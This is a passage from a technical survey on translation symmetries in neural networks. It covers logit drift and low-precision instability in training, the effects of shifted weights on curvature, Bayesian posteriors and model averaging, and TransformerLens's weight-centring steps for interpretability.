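| 57M | 0.508 | 0.102 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 109M | 0.344 | 0.231 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 221M | 0.412 | 0.253 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.061 |

Soft-capping, μ-loss and μ-centering each beat z-loss at all five sizes. The gaps among these three are too small to rank them, because each score comes from one run per learning rate and whether a run diverges depends partly on chance. Chance may also explain why z-loss did worse than weight decay at 57M.

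Weight decay helped only a little, and in the tied models it did worse than no remedy at two of the five sizes. Wortsman and colleagues had found that it reduced the divergence in their larger models, so its effect may depend on scale.

The strength of the penalty matters much more for z-loss than for μ-loss. In the 221M model, raising μ-loss's λ from 10⁻⁴ to 100 left the sensitivity at about 0.055. The same change to z-loss's λ raised it from 0.109 to 2.166. Z-loss did best at λ = 0.1, a thousand times the usual setting, but still did worse than both centring methods. Centring added 0.6% to the training time of the smallest untied model, compared with 6.4% for z-loss and 10% for soft-capping, although at 221M all three added less than 1%.

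### Failures late in long runs

Chen and colleagues studied training runs that appear stable for most of their length and then diverge permanently. They trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the compute-optimal amount. At high learning rates, the loss eventually stopped falling and began to rise steadily, while the logits grew faster and faster. When they trained 28-million-parameter models on 4 to 16 billion tokens, the shorter runs ended before the instability became visible, so a short trial run can miss it.

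Chen and colleagues trained these models with untied embeddings and no biases, and normalised the queries and keys to rule out instability in attention. They left out weight decay because it had delayed the failures in preliminary runs.

They then trained the small models on 16 billion tokens, changing only the precision of the output layer:

- In the 32-bit setting, the layer stores its weights and multiplies them in 32 bits.
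- In mixed precision, the standard choice for large models, it stores 32-bit weights but converts them to bfloat16 to multiply.
- In pure bfloat16, it also stores the weights and the optimiser's running averages in 16 bits.

The table shows how many runs failed, with a dash where there were no runs to compare. A run counts as failed if, in the second half of training, three evaluations in a row give a loss at least 0.01 above the best so far.

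| Output layer | η = 0.001 | η = 0.003 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.03 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| Mixed | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pure bfloat16 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The most direct evidence that rounding matters is that the logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but none of those runs failed. Pure bfloat16 can also lose small updates to rounding. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 3 leaves it at 3, because the next representable value is about 0.016 higher.

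Chen and colleagues measured the rounding error by recomputing the logits in 32 bits from the same hidden states and taking the root-mean-square difference. This error rose by orders of magnitude before each failure. Relative to the spread of the logits, it grew with the ratio of the mean logit's size to the standard deviation, as the spacing of bfloat16 numbers would suggest. For logits with a standard deviation of 5, the bfloat16 step around a mean of −10 is 0.0625, which hardly matters, but around a mean of −1,000 it is 4, nearly as large as the standard deviation.

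### Training the output layer with SGD

Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to train the output layer using SGD with momentum and the rest of the network using AdamW. SGD conserves w̄, as earlier sections showed, which prevents the drift. In mixed precision at η = 0.1, all five unprotected runs failed. This method, z-loss and μ-centering each prevented failure in all five runs and kept the rounding error bounded.

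Chen and colleagues conclude that the known remedies share a numerical mechanism. The low error alone is weak support, because any method that keeps logits small also keeps their rounding errors small, whether or not that is why the run stays stable. The precision experiment makes the conclusion much more plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not measure the error under soft-capping or weight decay.

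SGD needs strong momentum here because it lacks Adam's enlarged steps for rare tokens. Raising the momentum coefficient from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the long-run effect of a steady gradient by ten. In 404M models at η = 0.15, this lowered the final loss from 3.301 to 3.178, compared with 3.208 for μ-centering and 3.214 for z-loss. The lower momentum may explain why SGD did worse than Coupled Adam in the earlier ablation. In pure bfloat16, however, SGD reached a noticeably higher loss than the other remedies, apparently because it learned more slowly from the start.

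A 32-bit output layer is the simplest fix but takes the most time and memory. The layer is one of the largest matrix multiplications in the model, 32-bit multiplication is far slower than bfloat16, and the logits take twice the memory. SGD, by contrast, saves memory because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

These results all come from small models trained at learning rates well above normal. Chen and colleagues say their findings may not fully transfer to failures that arise naturally in larger models.

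### Drift or rounding as the cause

Stollenwerk and colleagues trace the failures to the shifted output embeddings and say that z-loss and soft-capping treat only the symptoms, while Chen and colleagues identify finite precision as the hidden cause. The two explanations overlap, because Stollenwerk and colleagues also attribute the damage to rounding, using the example with 128.5. They did not test higher precision, which they considered too resource-intensive.

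In Chen's long runs at η = 0.1, training failed only when logit drift was combined with bfloat16 arithmetic. Drift was harmless with a 32-bit output layer, as was bfloat16 with μ-centering. Which one to call the cause seems to depend mostly on which one an engineer would rather change.

In exact arithmetic, μ-centering would not change the predictions of an untied model without weight decay, so if it prevents a run from failing, rounding must have contributed to the failure. This reasoning applies to Stollenwerk's untied models, whose baseline had no weight decay. Centring cut the baseline's sensitivity from 0.31–0.51 to 0.03–0.06 across all five model sizes, which is unlikely to be chance. The results for tied models are harder to interpret because centring also changes the vectors that enter the network.

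It is less clear how rounding causes runs to fail. Chen and colleagues emphasise errors in computing the logits, but one of their tests complicates this explanation. When a model is very confident, standard cross-entropy code can round the correct token's gradient to zero, so that the gradient no longer sums to zero over the vocabulary. When they corrected this, no runs failed in mixed precision at η = 0.1, even though the logits and rounding errors kept growing well beyond those of the z-loss runs. In pure bfloat16, all five corrected runs still failed, but later.

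So in mixed precision, large errors in the logits were not enough to ruin a run of this length. Errors in the gradient apparently contributed, and drift would make them worse. The gradient passed back to the hidden state includes w̄ times the sum of the logit gradients. That sum is zero in exact arithmetic, but if rounding leaves it at 0.001, the gradient passed to the rest of the network has an error of 0.001w̄, which grows with the drift.

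### Logit growth outside the offset

The mean square of the logits equals the square of their mean plus their variance. Only the mean can change without affecting predictions. Chen and colleagues plot the length of the logit vector for most of their runs. That length depends on both the mean and the variance, so its growth alone does not show that the mean is growing in magnitude.

The spread of the logits can also become extreme. Chen and colleagues also examined sudden spikes, in which the loss jumps and then usually recovers. At the peak of one spike, a 162M model had to predict the rest of "Commandery" after "Command". It gave the fragment "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss at that position was 610. The standard deviation of the logits was 122. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the standard deviation to 6.9 and the loss to 12.7. A shared offset cancels in the softmax, so in exact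 arithmetic it cannot raise the loss to 610. These models used RMSNorm without learned gains, and adding the gains removed the sudden spikes in all five pairs of runs.

The same kind of model gives a direct test of how much μ-centering can do. These are the final losses of 404M models, with an asterisk where the loss spiked and did not recover:

| Output layer | η = 0.1 | η = 0.175 | η = 0.21 | η = 0.3 |
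|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.295 | 11.125* | 11.006* | 28.241* |
| AdamW with μ-centering | 3.172 | 3.231 | 5.144* | 7.115* |
| AdamW with z-loss | 3.161 | 3.249 | 3.289 | 6.588* |
| SGD, momentum 0.99 | 3.186 | 3.173 | 3.169 | 3.167 |

Centring extended the usable range of learning rates, but the centred models still failed at 0.21 and above. Their mean logit was zero apart from rounding, so drift cannot explain those failures. The output layer is still probably the source, because switching only that layer from AdamW to SGD prevented them. SGD conserves w̄, but it also takes much smaller steps than Adam on the embeddings of rare tokens, so it changes the differences between logits more slowly. In the long runs at η = 0.3, every version with AdamW in the output layer failed, including those with z-loss or μ-centering, while the version with SGD stayed stable.

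## Curvature, Bayesian posteriors and comparisons between models

Researchers often judge a trained network by how sharply the loss curves around its weights, how uncertain those weights are, or how far they lie from another model's weights. A pure translation symmetry does not change the curvature, but it can greatly change the size of the weights and the distance between models' weights.

### Curvature is the same at every shifted copy

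Along a pure translation, ∇L(θ + αv) = ∇L(θ) for every θ. Differentiating both sides in θ gives

H(θ + αv) = H(θ).

The Hessian, including its trace and largest eigenvalue, is therefore the same at every shifted copy, so a pure translation cannot make a minimum look sharper or flatter.

Rescaling parameters can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function they compute. For example, the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and at those points its one nonzero Hessian eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂². This eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although the product is the same at both points. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that earlier work used such changes in curvature to question claims about flat minima and generalisation.

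Kim focuses on gradients. Multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves the output unchanged, but divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. In one sentiment classifier, a gradient-based pruning rule removed different heads from two equivalent versions, and accuracy after pruning was 50.92% for one and 94.84% for the other. A translation could not cause this, because it leaves every gradient unchanged. It can, however, change scores that multiply each weight by its gradient, while reciprocal rescaling does not change those scores.

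Compensated shifts can also change curvature. In the network y = a(wx + b) + c, with half the squared error as the loss, the curvature along a is the average of (wx + b)². If wx + b has mean 0 and variance 1, the curvature is 1. Raising b by 100 and lowering c by 100a leaves the function unchanged but raises the curvature to 10,001.

Each independent pure translation adds an exact zero eigenvalue, because the Hessian maps the translation's direction v to zero. The Hessian of GPT-2 small's loss has at least 57,112 zero eigenvalues at every point in parameter space. At a minimum of the loss, the compensated shifts raise this to at least 149,272. Any measure that uses the determinant of the Hessian must leave these directions out, since a single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero. Adding an L2 penalty (λ/2)|θ|² to the loss raises every eigenvalue by λ, so the flat directions then have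 curvature λ.

Sharpness measures that perturb each weight in proportion to its size depend on the shift. In the earlier softmax with two weights, (0.549, −0.549) and (10.549, 9.451) both give class 1 a probability of 0.75. Changing each weight by up to 1% can lower that probability to 0.748 in the first case and 0.711 in the second.

Weight norms have the same problem. An output matrix with 50,304 rows and 1,024 columns, whose entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, has a norm of about 144. Adding 0.1 to every entry raises the norm to 732 without changing any prediction. A generalisation measure based on this norm would differ greatly between the original and shifted models. Shifting the weights after training also changes their distance from initialisation, but under plain gradient descent, shifting them before training does not.

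### The posterior along a flat direction is the prior

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each weight. Before any data is observed, this distribution is the prior, usually a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance σ² for every weight. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood (the probability of the training data given the weights) and normalising gives the posterior.

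Let t be the weights' coordinate along a flat direction, and let θ⊥ stand for all the perpendicular coordinates. The Gaussian prior splits into p(t)p(θ⊥), and the likelihood does not depend on t. So

p(t, θ⊥ | data) = p(t) p(θ⊥ | data).

The coordinate t keeps its prior distribution and stays independent of the other coordinates, no matter how much data is observed. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) makes the general point that weights can remain uncertain after the data have fully determined the function. Its main example is a ReLU network with more neurons than it needs, in which several neurons can together compute what one could compute alone.

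In the two-weight softmax with σ² = 1, unlimited data would fix w₁ − w₂ at 1.099, but w₁ + w₂ would keep its prior variance of 2. The posterior for w₁ alone would have mean 0.549 and standard deviation 0.71, and that spread would not affect the predictions.

*Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) shows that a Gaussian prior of this kind gives equal probability to equivalent copies of a network that are related by an orthogonal transformation, such as a reordering of neurons. Translations change the norm, so shifted copies have different prior probabilities. The setting (10.549, 9.451) is less probable than (0.549, −0.549) by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. The most probable setting is always centred, as it was with an L2 penalty.

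*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) leaves the softmax symmetry out of its analysis because it involves "at most, one degree of freedom". This is correct for the logits, but a softmax layer with d inputs and a bias has d + 1 flat directions in its parameters. Leaving them out of the analysis still does not affect predictions, and a sampler could draw those coordinates from the prior.

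### A factorised approximation with two weights

Exact posteriors take too much computation for most networks. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, often a factorised Gaussian, in which all weights are independent. It fits q by maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the average log-likelihood under q minus the KL divergence from q to the prior. The ELBO falls short of its maximum possible value by exactly the KL divergence from q to the posterior.

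Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, study how translations affect this choice. Their example predicts y as the average of the weights plus noise. With two weights,

y = (w₁ + w₂)/2 + noise,

so raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount changes nothing. Let each weight have prior variance 2, which gives their average a prior variance of 1. Let the noise have variance 1, and suppose the only observation is y = 1.

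The exact posterior has mean (0.5, 0.5). Its variance is 1 along (1, 1), where the data are informative, and still 2 along the flat direction (1, −1). These unequal variances make the weights negatively correlated, which a factorised Gaussian cannot represent. If it gives both weights variance s, it has variance s in every direction:

| Variance s | Variance of the predicted average | ELBO shortfall |
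|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 (exact) | 0.097 |
| 4/3 | 0.667 | 0.059 |
| 2 (as in the prior) | 1.000 | 0.153 |

The best score is at s = 4/3, although s = 1 gives exactly the right predictions.

Kurle and colleagues explain this by comparing q with a second distribution that spreads q's likelihood factor evenly over all the translations. The two distributions have the same average log-likelihood, but q's ELBO is lower by the KL divergence from q to the spread version. They call this difference the invariance gap. At s = 1, the spread version is the exact posterior, so the gap is the full 0.097. Widening q to s = 4/3 reduces the gap to 0.036 and worsens the fit by only 0.023.

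The gap disappears only when q equals the prior, which is already factorised and therefore loses nothing by ignoring correlations. Maximising the ELBO thus pulls q towards the prior. The pull strengthens with more weights, because one observation informs a single direction and leaves K − 1 flat. Kurle and colleagues give each of K weights prior variance K, so that the average always has prior variance 1:

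| Weights K | Exact variance of the average | Best factorised variance | Gap if q predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 9.56 |

With the numbers used here, a factorised Gaussian that predicts correctly has a lower ELBO than the prior when there are six or more weights. Choosing between them by ELBO therefore selects the prior, which ignores the data.

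Only the variance collapses in this model. Maximising the ELBO directly keeps the mean of every weight at 0.5, whereas Kurle and colleagues' formula for the best factorised approximation would shrink it towards zero as K grows. A lemma in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the mean should not shrink, because when the exact posterior is Gaussian, the best factorised Gaussian has the same mean.

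### How far the result applies to softmax and bias shifts

The flat directions in Kurle and colleagues' example depend on the data. In the two-weight model, also observing w₁ − w₂ would remove the flat direction. For deep networks, Kurle and colleagues consider changes to a neuron's incoming weights that preserve its value on a given input. Most of these changes would alter its value on other inputs, so they are not translation symmetries in the sense used here.

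A softmax layer is affected much less. For a Gaussian posterior, Odgers and colleagues show that the best factorised variance of each weight is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances along the principal directions, where each direction counts in proportion to the square of that weight's entry in the direction's unit vector. One column of an output matrix has V entries and only one flat direction, in which all the entries are equal, so that direction counts for 1/V of the total. If the data reduce the variance to s in each of the other V − 1 directions, the factorised variance is at most sV/(V − 1). This exceeds s by no more than 0.002% with 50,304 tokens, but can be up to twice s with two classes.

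A redundant key bias causes no gap, because each of its entries is a flat direction by itself. A factorised Gaussian can therefore give each entry its prior distribution without affecting any other weight.

### Later work on the gap

Kurle and colleagues ran no experiments and had no efficient way to calculate the gap in deep networks. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) also notes the lack of a practical algorithm and calls the problem an interesting direction for future work. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, built a remedy, but for permutations of neurons. Permutations create many separate peaks in the posterior, and a single Gaussian can settle between them, where the weights may compute a worse function. Translation symmetry instead stretches one peak into a ridge, so averaging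 weights along it doesn't change the function the network computes.

Odgers and colleagues extend the two-weight result to linear regression with any inputs. They prove that, with the usual Gaussian prior, a factorised approximation overestimates predictive variance on average over the training inputs, even though it underestimates the total variance of the weights. The two-weight example shows both effects, since the approximation's variance is 4/3 of the exact value along (1, 1) and 2/3 of it along (1, −1).

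This may partly explain why narrowing an approximate posterior often improves predictions. Multiplying the factorised variance by 3/4 would give exactly the right uncertainty for the average of the two weights, but it would worsen the error along (1, −1), which would matter for a test input whose prediction depended on w₁ − w₂.

### Shifted copies raise no barrier to averaging

Averaging the weights of two models can combine their strengths, but the averaged model may perform worse than either. Researchers test for this by measuring the loss along the straight line between the two models' weights. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two models' losses.

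Every point on the line segment between θ and a shifted copy θ + αv has the form θ + sαv, with s between 0 and 1. The network computes the same function at all of these points, so the loss is constant along the segment and there is no barrier.

The result extends to two different models. Shift model A by αv and model B by βv, then average them with weights s and 1 − s:

s(θ_A + αv) + (1 − s)(θ_B + βv) = sθ_A + (1 − s)θ_B + (sα + (1 − s)β)v.

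Translating the models' parameters along v adds a multiple of v to their average, so the average computes the same function as before. Translations alone neither create nor remove a barrier, so there is no need to align them before plain averaging.

Permutations behave differently. Take a network with two ReLU neurons that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

The first neuron has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the neurons gives an equivalent network, but averaging the weights of the two versions sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x. Tran and colleagues note that such reorderings can make identical models look far apart, which is why alignment methods match neurons before averaging.

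Zhao and colleagues distinguish discrete symmetries, which make separate copies of a minimum, from continuous ones, which join equivalent minima into connected sets. The straight line between two points in a connected set can leave the set. In the earlier rescaling example, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have product 1, but their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), has product 3.025.

A compensated shift in one model can also change the function computed by the parameter average of two different models. Suppose both models compute a(wx + b) + c with w = 1 and b = c = 0, but a = 1 in the first and a = 3 in the second. Averaging their parameters gives a model that computes 2x. Raising b by 10 and lowering c by 10 in the first model leaves its function unchanged, but the averaged model then computes 2(x + 5) − 5 = 2x + 5. Absorbing redundant biases in the same way in both models before averaging would prevent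 this error.

### Centring before measuring distance

Distances and cosines between raw weights can make equivalent matrices look different and unrelated ones look similar. For the output matrix above, adding 0.1 to every entry moves it a distance of 718, about five times its original norm. The cosine between the original and the shifted copy is 0.20, although they make identical predictions. Two unrelated random matrices of this kind have a cosine near zero, but adding 0.1 to every entry of both raises it to 0.96.

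Centring both models first removes these effects. For one flat direction v, it replaces θ with

θ − (⟨θ, v⟩/|v|²)v.

For an untied output matrix, this means subtracting the mean row from every row. With several flat directions, one should project out their span, since subtracting overlapping directions one after another can leave a remainder. The distance between the centred models is the smallest distance between any shifted copies of the two. If it is zero, the models differ only by translations. The same projection makes weight norms comparable.

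Centring also matters for methods that match neurons by their weights. Theus and colleagues score matches partly by the inner products of the neurons' output weights. In LayerNorm models of width 768, adding 0.1 to every output weight of one neuron in each model raises their inner product by 7.7 if the weights were centred. The inner product of a neuron's output weights with themselves is only about 0.3 if they have standard deviation 0.02. The shift could therefore change which neurons the method pairs, although it doesn't change either model's outputs. Theus and colleagues avoid this when they fold LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the preceding weights.

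## Rewriting a trained transformer in centred form

Shifted copies of a network compute the same function, so a researcher can study whichever copy is easiest to read. TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda created for reverse-engineering language models, automatically makes five changes to the weights to produce a more readable copy. These changes don't affect the probabilities that a model like GPT-2 outputs. *GLF-Q* (2026), a method for running vision transformers on low-precision numbers, uses some of the same changes to turn LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

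The table lists the changes in order. A reading matrix W takes its input from a LayerNorm, a writing matrix A adds its output to the residual stream, and P subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries.

| Step | Operation | Average over | Should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold LayerNorm's gain and bias | b → b + Wβ, then W → W diag(γ) | – | Outputs of the reading layers |
| Centre the reading matrices | W → WP | The d stream entries, in each row | Outputs of the reading layers |
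| Centre the writing weights | A → PA, b → Pb | The d stream entries, in each column | Output of every LayerNorm |
| Centre the unembedding | W → W − 1w̄ᵀ | The V tokens, in each column | Log-probabilities |
| Fold the value biases | b_O → b_O + W_O b_V, then b_V → 0 | – | Output of each attention layer |

TransformerLens stores these matrices transposed. Its code therefore averages reading matrices over their first axis, and writing matrices and the unembedding over their last.

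### The reading side

After the first step, the LayerNorm only subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. This step has to add Wβ to the linear layer's bias before multiplying W by the gain γ. For example, if the earlier LayerNorm with γ = (1, 2, 4, 0.5) has β = (0, 0, 0, 1) and one row of W is (1, 1, 1, 1), then for the normalized vector n = (1.342, −0.447, 0.447, −1.342), the row's output is 1.565 from the gain term plus 1 from β. The fold adds 1 to the row's bias and changes the row to (1, 2, 4, 0.5). Multiplying by the gain first would have added only 0.5 to the bias.

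The fold is exact if it is applied to every matrix that reads the LayerNorm's output and each of those matrices has a bias to absorb β. GPT-Neo has no query, key or value biases, so TransformerLens' *weight_processing* module creates them, filled with zeros, before folding. GPT-2's unembedding also needs a new bias, the 50,257-entry vector Wβ. Kobayashi and colleagues found word frequencies in this term.

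Folding the gain also changes the irrelevant direction of each row from 1/γ to the all-ones vector, so the next step can remove it by subtracting the row's mean. The mean of (1, 2, 4, 0.5) is 1.875, which leaves (−0.875, 0.125, 2.125, −1.375), and the product with n is still 1.565. Centring the original row before folding would have reduced it to zeros, making the product 0 instead of 1.565.

### The writing side

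TransformerLens centres the token and position embeddings along with the output matrices and biases of the attention and feedforward layers. In a vision transformer, *GLF-Q* also centres the class token, an extra vector that the model uses to classify the image, and the layer that turns image patches into vectors.

The step is exact if everything that reads the stream applies LayerNorm first. Forgetting to centre one of the matrices that write to the stream doesn't change the model's output in TransformerLens, because its LayerNorms still subtract the mean. It can change the output when RMSNorm replaces LayerNorm. Jiang and colleagues point out that the stream keeps a mean of zero if and only if the first block's input and the output of every later layer have mean zero.

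The benefit of this step is unclear. In TransformerLens's technical notes, the writer admits to having "no idea" why removing the dimension is useful. The angles that Gupta and colleagues measured suggest that centring would have a small effect, shortening GPT-2 XL's residual stream vectors by about 2% on average and those of the other LayerNorm models by less than 0.03%.

### The unembedding and the value biases

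The unembedding reads from the residual stream, so the second step has already centred each token's row over its d entries. The fourth step centres the matrix over the vocabulary by subtracting the mean of all the token rows from each row. It also subtracts the mean of any logit bias, including one created by folding β, so that the mean logit is zero. This step leaves the output probabilities unchanged if the logits go straight into a softmax.

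It is easy to mix up the two axes. In GPT-2, comparing log-probabilities would not show the mistake, because centring the rows a second time changes nothing. It is therefore worth also checking that the mean logit is zero.

Folding the value biases is exact if the attention weights sum to one. It has to come after the LayerNorm fold, which adds W_Vβ to the value biases and would otherwise make them nonzero again. Once the value biases are folded, a head's output no longer includes a constant that could equally be assigned to the whole layer.

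These steps remove all but 9,983 of the 149,272 flat directions counted earlier in GPT-2 small. The key biases account for 9,216 of those left, because no step sets them to zero. The other 767 remain because a vector with mean zero can still be moved from the position embeddings to the token embeddings. TransformerLens has an optional extra step that chooses a standard basis inside each attention head, which is off by default because it is slow and few analyses need it.

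### Division by the standard deviation

Fixed weights cannot absorb LayerNorm's division, because the divisor depends on the input. Doubling a vector doubles its standard deviation, so the output stays the same (apart from the effect of ε), which no linear layer can reproduce.

The notes in TransformerLens recommend treating the divisor as a constant for most purposes. For each token, a LayerNorm divides the whole stream by one number, so it scales every component's contribution by the same factor. The approximation works less well for a component that makes up much of the stream. Suppose the centred stream is (3, −1, 1, −3), with a standard deviation of 2.236, and one head contributed (2, 0, 0, −2). Removing that head leaves (1, −1, 1, −1), with a standard deviation of 1, so everything else in the stream reaches the next layer more than twice as strongly. An analysis with a fixed divisor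 would miss this change. Some researchers have instead fine-tuned models to work without LayerNorm.

### Checking the result

A check on the whole procedure should compare log-probabilities, because the raw logits will differ even when the rewrite is correct. GPT-2 small's mean logit can exceed 200 in absolute value, so centring the unembedding can shift every logit by that much.

According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* guide, the largest rounding difference between the library's unprocessed logits and the original model's is usually below 0.00005 in 32-bit arithmetic with a plain attention implementation, and below 0.01 in bfloat16. These limits seem a reasonable starting point for log-probabilities as well. Running both versions in 64-bit arithmetic can help distinguish rounding from a bug, because a rounding difference should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude,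 while a difference caused by a bug will stay the same size.

To find a bug, the guide recommends first checking the model without any processing, then switching on one step at a time until the outputs diverge. It suggests starting with a single token, where most bugs already appear. But a single token attends only to itself, with a weight of one, so detecting a mistake in folding the queries or keys requires longer inputs.

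### Which steps are valid for which models

The table shows what the algebra allows for five models.

| Model | Fold the norm's gain | Centre reading and writing weights | Centre the unembedding | Fold value biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes, with a separate unembedding | Yes | Yes, with a separate unembedding | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | Yes | Has none |
| Gemma 2 | Only where the norm feeds a linear layer | No | No | Has none |
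| OLMo 2 | Final norm only | No | Yes | Has none |
| gpt-oss | Yes, including router and experts | No | Yes | No |

RMSNorm rules out both kinds of centring around the residual stream, because the stream's mean affects the norm's output. The RMSNorm gain can still be folded into the next matrix. Some models store this gain minus one, so the software has to add one before folding. Centring the unembedding depends only on the final softmax, so it works with either norm.

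Centring the unembedding is invalid for Gemma 2 because the model soft-caps its logits, and adding the same constant to every logit before the cap changes the probabilities. TransformerLens' older loader, *HookedTransformer.py*, skips this step for models with soft-capping and prints a warning.

GPT-2 ties its weights, using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so folding the final LayerNorm gain into that matrix, or subtracting its mean row, would also change the vectors that enter the network. Both steps are exact once the unembedding has its own copy. In GPT-2 small, the copy adds 38.6 million parameters, about 31% of the original total.

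OLMo 2 normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so no linear layer directly follows the norm to absorb its gain. The loader therefore skips folding for OLMo 2, even at the final norm, where it would have been possible. It also skips folding for mixture-of-experts models, although folding would be valid there if the gain were folded into both the router and every expert's input matrices. The value biases of gpt-oss cannot be moved because its attention sinks make the attention weights sum to less than one.

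### What TransformerLens 3.0 changed

Before version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, TransformerLens's standard loading function returned the processed weights unless users asked for the originals. Version 3.0's new loader, TransformerBridge, keeps the weights as published on Hugging Face by default. Users who want the older processing can call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies all five steps unless they switch off individual ones.

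Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that earlier versions reimplemented every architecture inside the library, which made new models slow to add, and any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce bugs. TransformerBridge wraps the original implementation instead, and it supported 48 architectures at its release. The reason for this change had little to do with flat directions. The older loader still works in version 3, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

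Compatibility mode overwrites the weights, so recovering the originals requires reloading the model. Its documentation also warns against calling it twice. A second subtraction of the mean would change nothing in exact arithmetic, since the mean is already zero, but it can add rounding error.

People who update old code can miss the effect of this change because the names for reading internal activations still work. An old notebook with an updated loading line can run without errors but produce different numbers.

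### Raw or processed weights

Processed weights suit analyses that work directly with matrices. A gain and the matrix after it act only as a product, so interpreting them separately is of little use. Centring the unembedding removes contributions that raise every logit equally and so have no effect on the prediction.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* guide goes further, recommending processed weights for measuring how much each component contributes to a logit and describing the results from raw weights as wrong. They are wrong if the code leaves out the gain γ because it was written for weights whose unembedding already includes it. In the example with the row (1, 1, 1, 1), such code would multiply the row by n and get 0 instead of 1.565. Code that applies γ and subtracts the mean itself gets the right answer from the raw weights.

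Other tools are designed for models loaded without folding. Tuned Lens, which reads predictions from a model's intermediate layers, applies the final LayerNorm itself, so its tutorial loads GPT-2 with folding switched off.

The advantage of raw weights is that they match the model everyone else uses, so their logits can be compared directly with published ones. They also avoid the extra rounding that folding causes at low precision. The product of a gain and a weight usually has more digits than bfloat16 can store, so rounding it can change the weight by up to 0.4%. Users of the older loader are advised against processing in reduced precision for this reason, though processing and running the model in 32 bits largely avoids the problem.

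Small errors can matter more in mixture-of-experts models, where they may send a token to a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports that the errors in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision, and recommends skipping the processing or raising the precision. The figure does not separate errors caused by processing from those caused by the library's reimplementation of the model, so it is weak evidence against processing.

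Where GPT-2 small's offsets are largest, bfloat16 rounds its logits to multiples of 2. A version centred in 32 bits before conversion would round them much more finely, so its probabilities could be closer to the exact ones even where they differ from the published model's.

Jiang and colleagues warn that equivalent parameters can converge at very different speeds under gradient descent, which is a reason to keep the original weights for fine-tuning. They convert the weights for each forward and backward pass but apply the updates to the originals. A converted model can still train well. In the fine-tuning test by Guo and colleagues, keeping the writing weights centred gave a test loss of 0.2430, lower than with either LayerNorm or plain RMSNorm. Because of dropout, the centred model was not exactly equivalent to the LayerNorm model during training.

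Results from the two settings agree on probabilities, losses, attention weights and the activations of feedforward neurons, apart from rounding. Raw logits and weight norms are not comparable. For example, the row (1, 1, 1, 1) has length 2, while its folded and centred version has length 2.68, although both have the same effect in the model. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, can misclassify centred vectors if it was trained on raw ones, because centring a stream vector with mean μ lowers the probe's score by μ times the sum of the probe's weights.

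## Reading logits when only their differences matter

Interpretability researchers often describe part of a language model by its effect on the logits, as in "this head promotes the token *Paris*". Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the description is incomplete unless they also specify what the *Paris* logit increased relative to.

### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

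The logit lens applies a model's final normalization and unembedding W to the residual stream h at an earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h)).

The result is roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the top token and may rely on information that does not appear as a top token. The method also assumes that earlier layers use the same directions as the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

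Direct logit attribution splits the final logits by component. The final stream r is the sum of the embeddings and everything the attention and feedforward layers wrote. If σ is the standard deviation of r, a component that wrote the vector c contributes

aᵢ = wᵢ · (γ ⊙ Pc)/σ

to the logit of token i, where P subtracts the mean and γ is the final LayerNorm's gain. These contributions and the constant wᵢ · β add up exactly to the logit (ignoring ε).

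### The sign of a contribution can be reversed at will

Adding the same vector u to every row of W in an untied model changes each component's contribution to every logit by u · (γ ⊙ Pc)/σ. This change differs between components but is the same for all tokens, so the predictions do not change.

If u = −w_A, where w_A is token A's row, that row becomes zero and no component contributes to A's logit on any input. If u = −2w_A, the row becomes −w_A, and every component that "promoted A" now "suppresses" it. In both cases, the model gives A the same probability as before.

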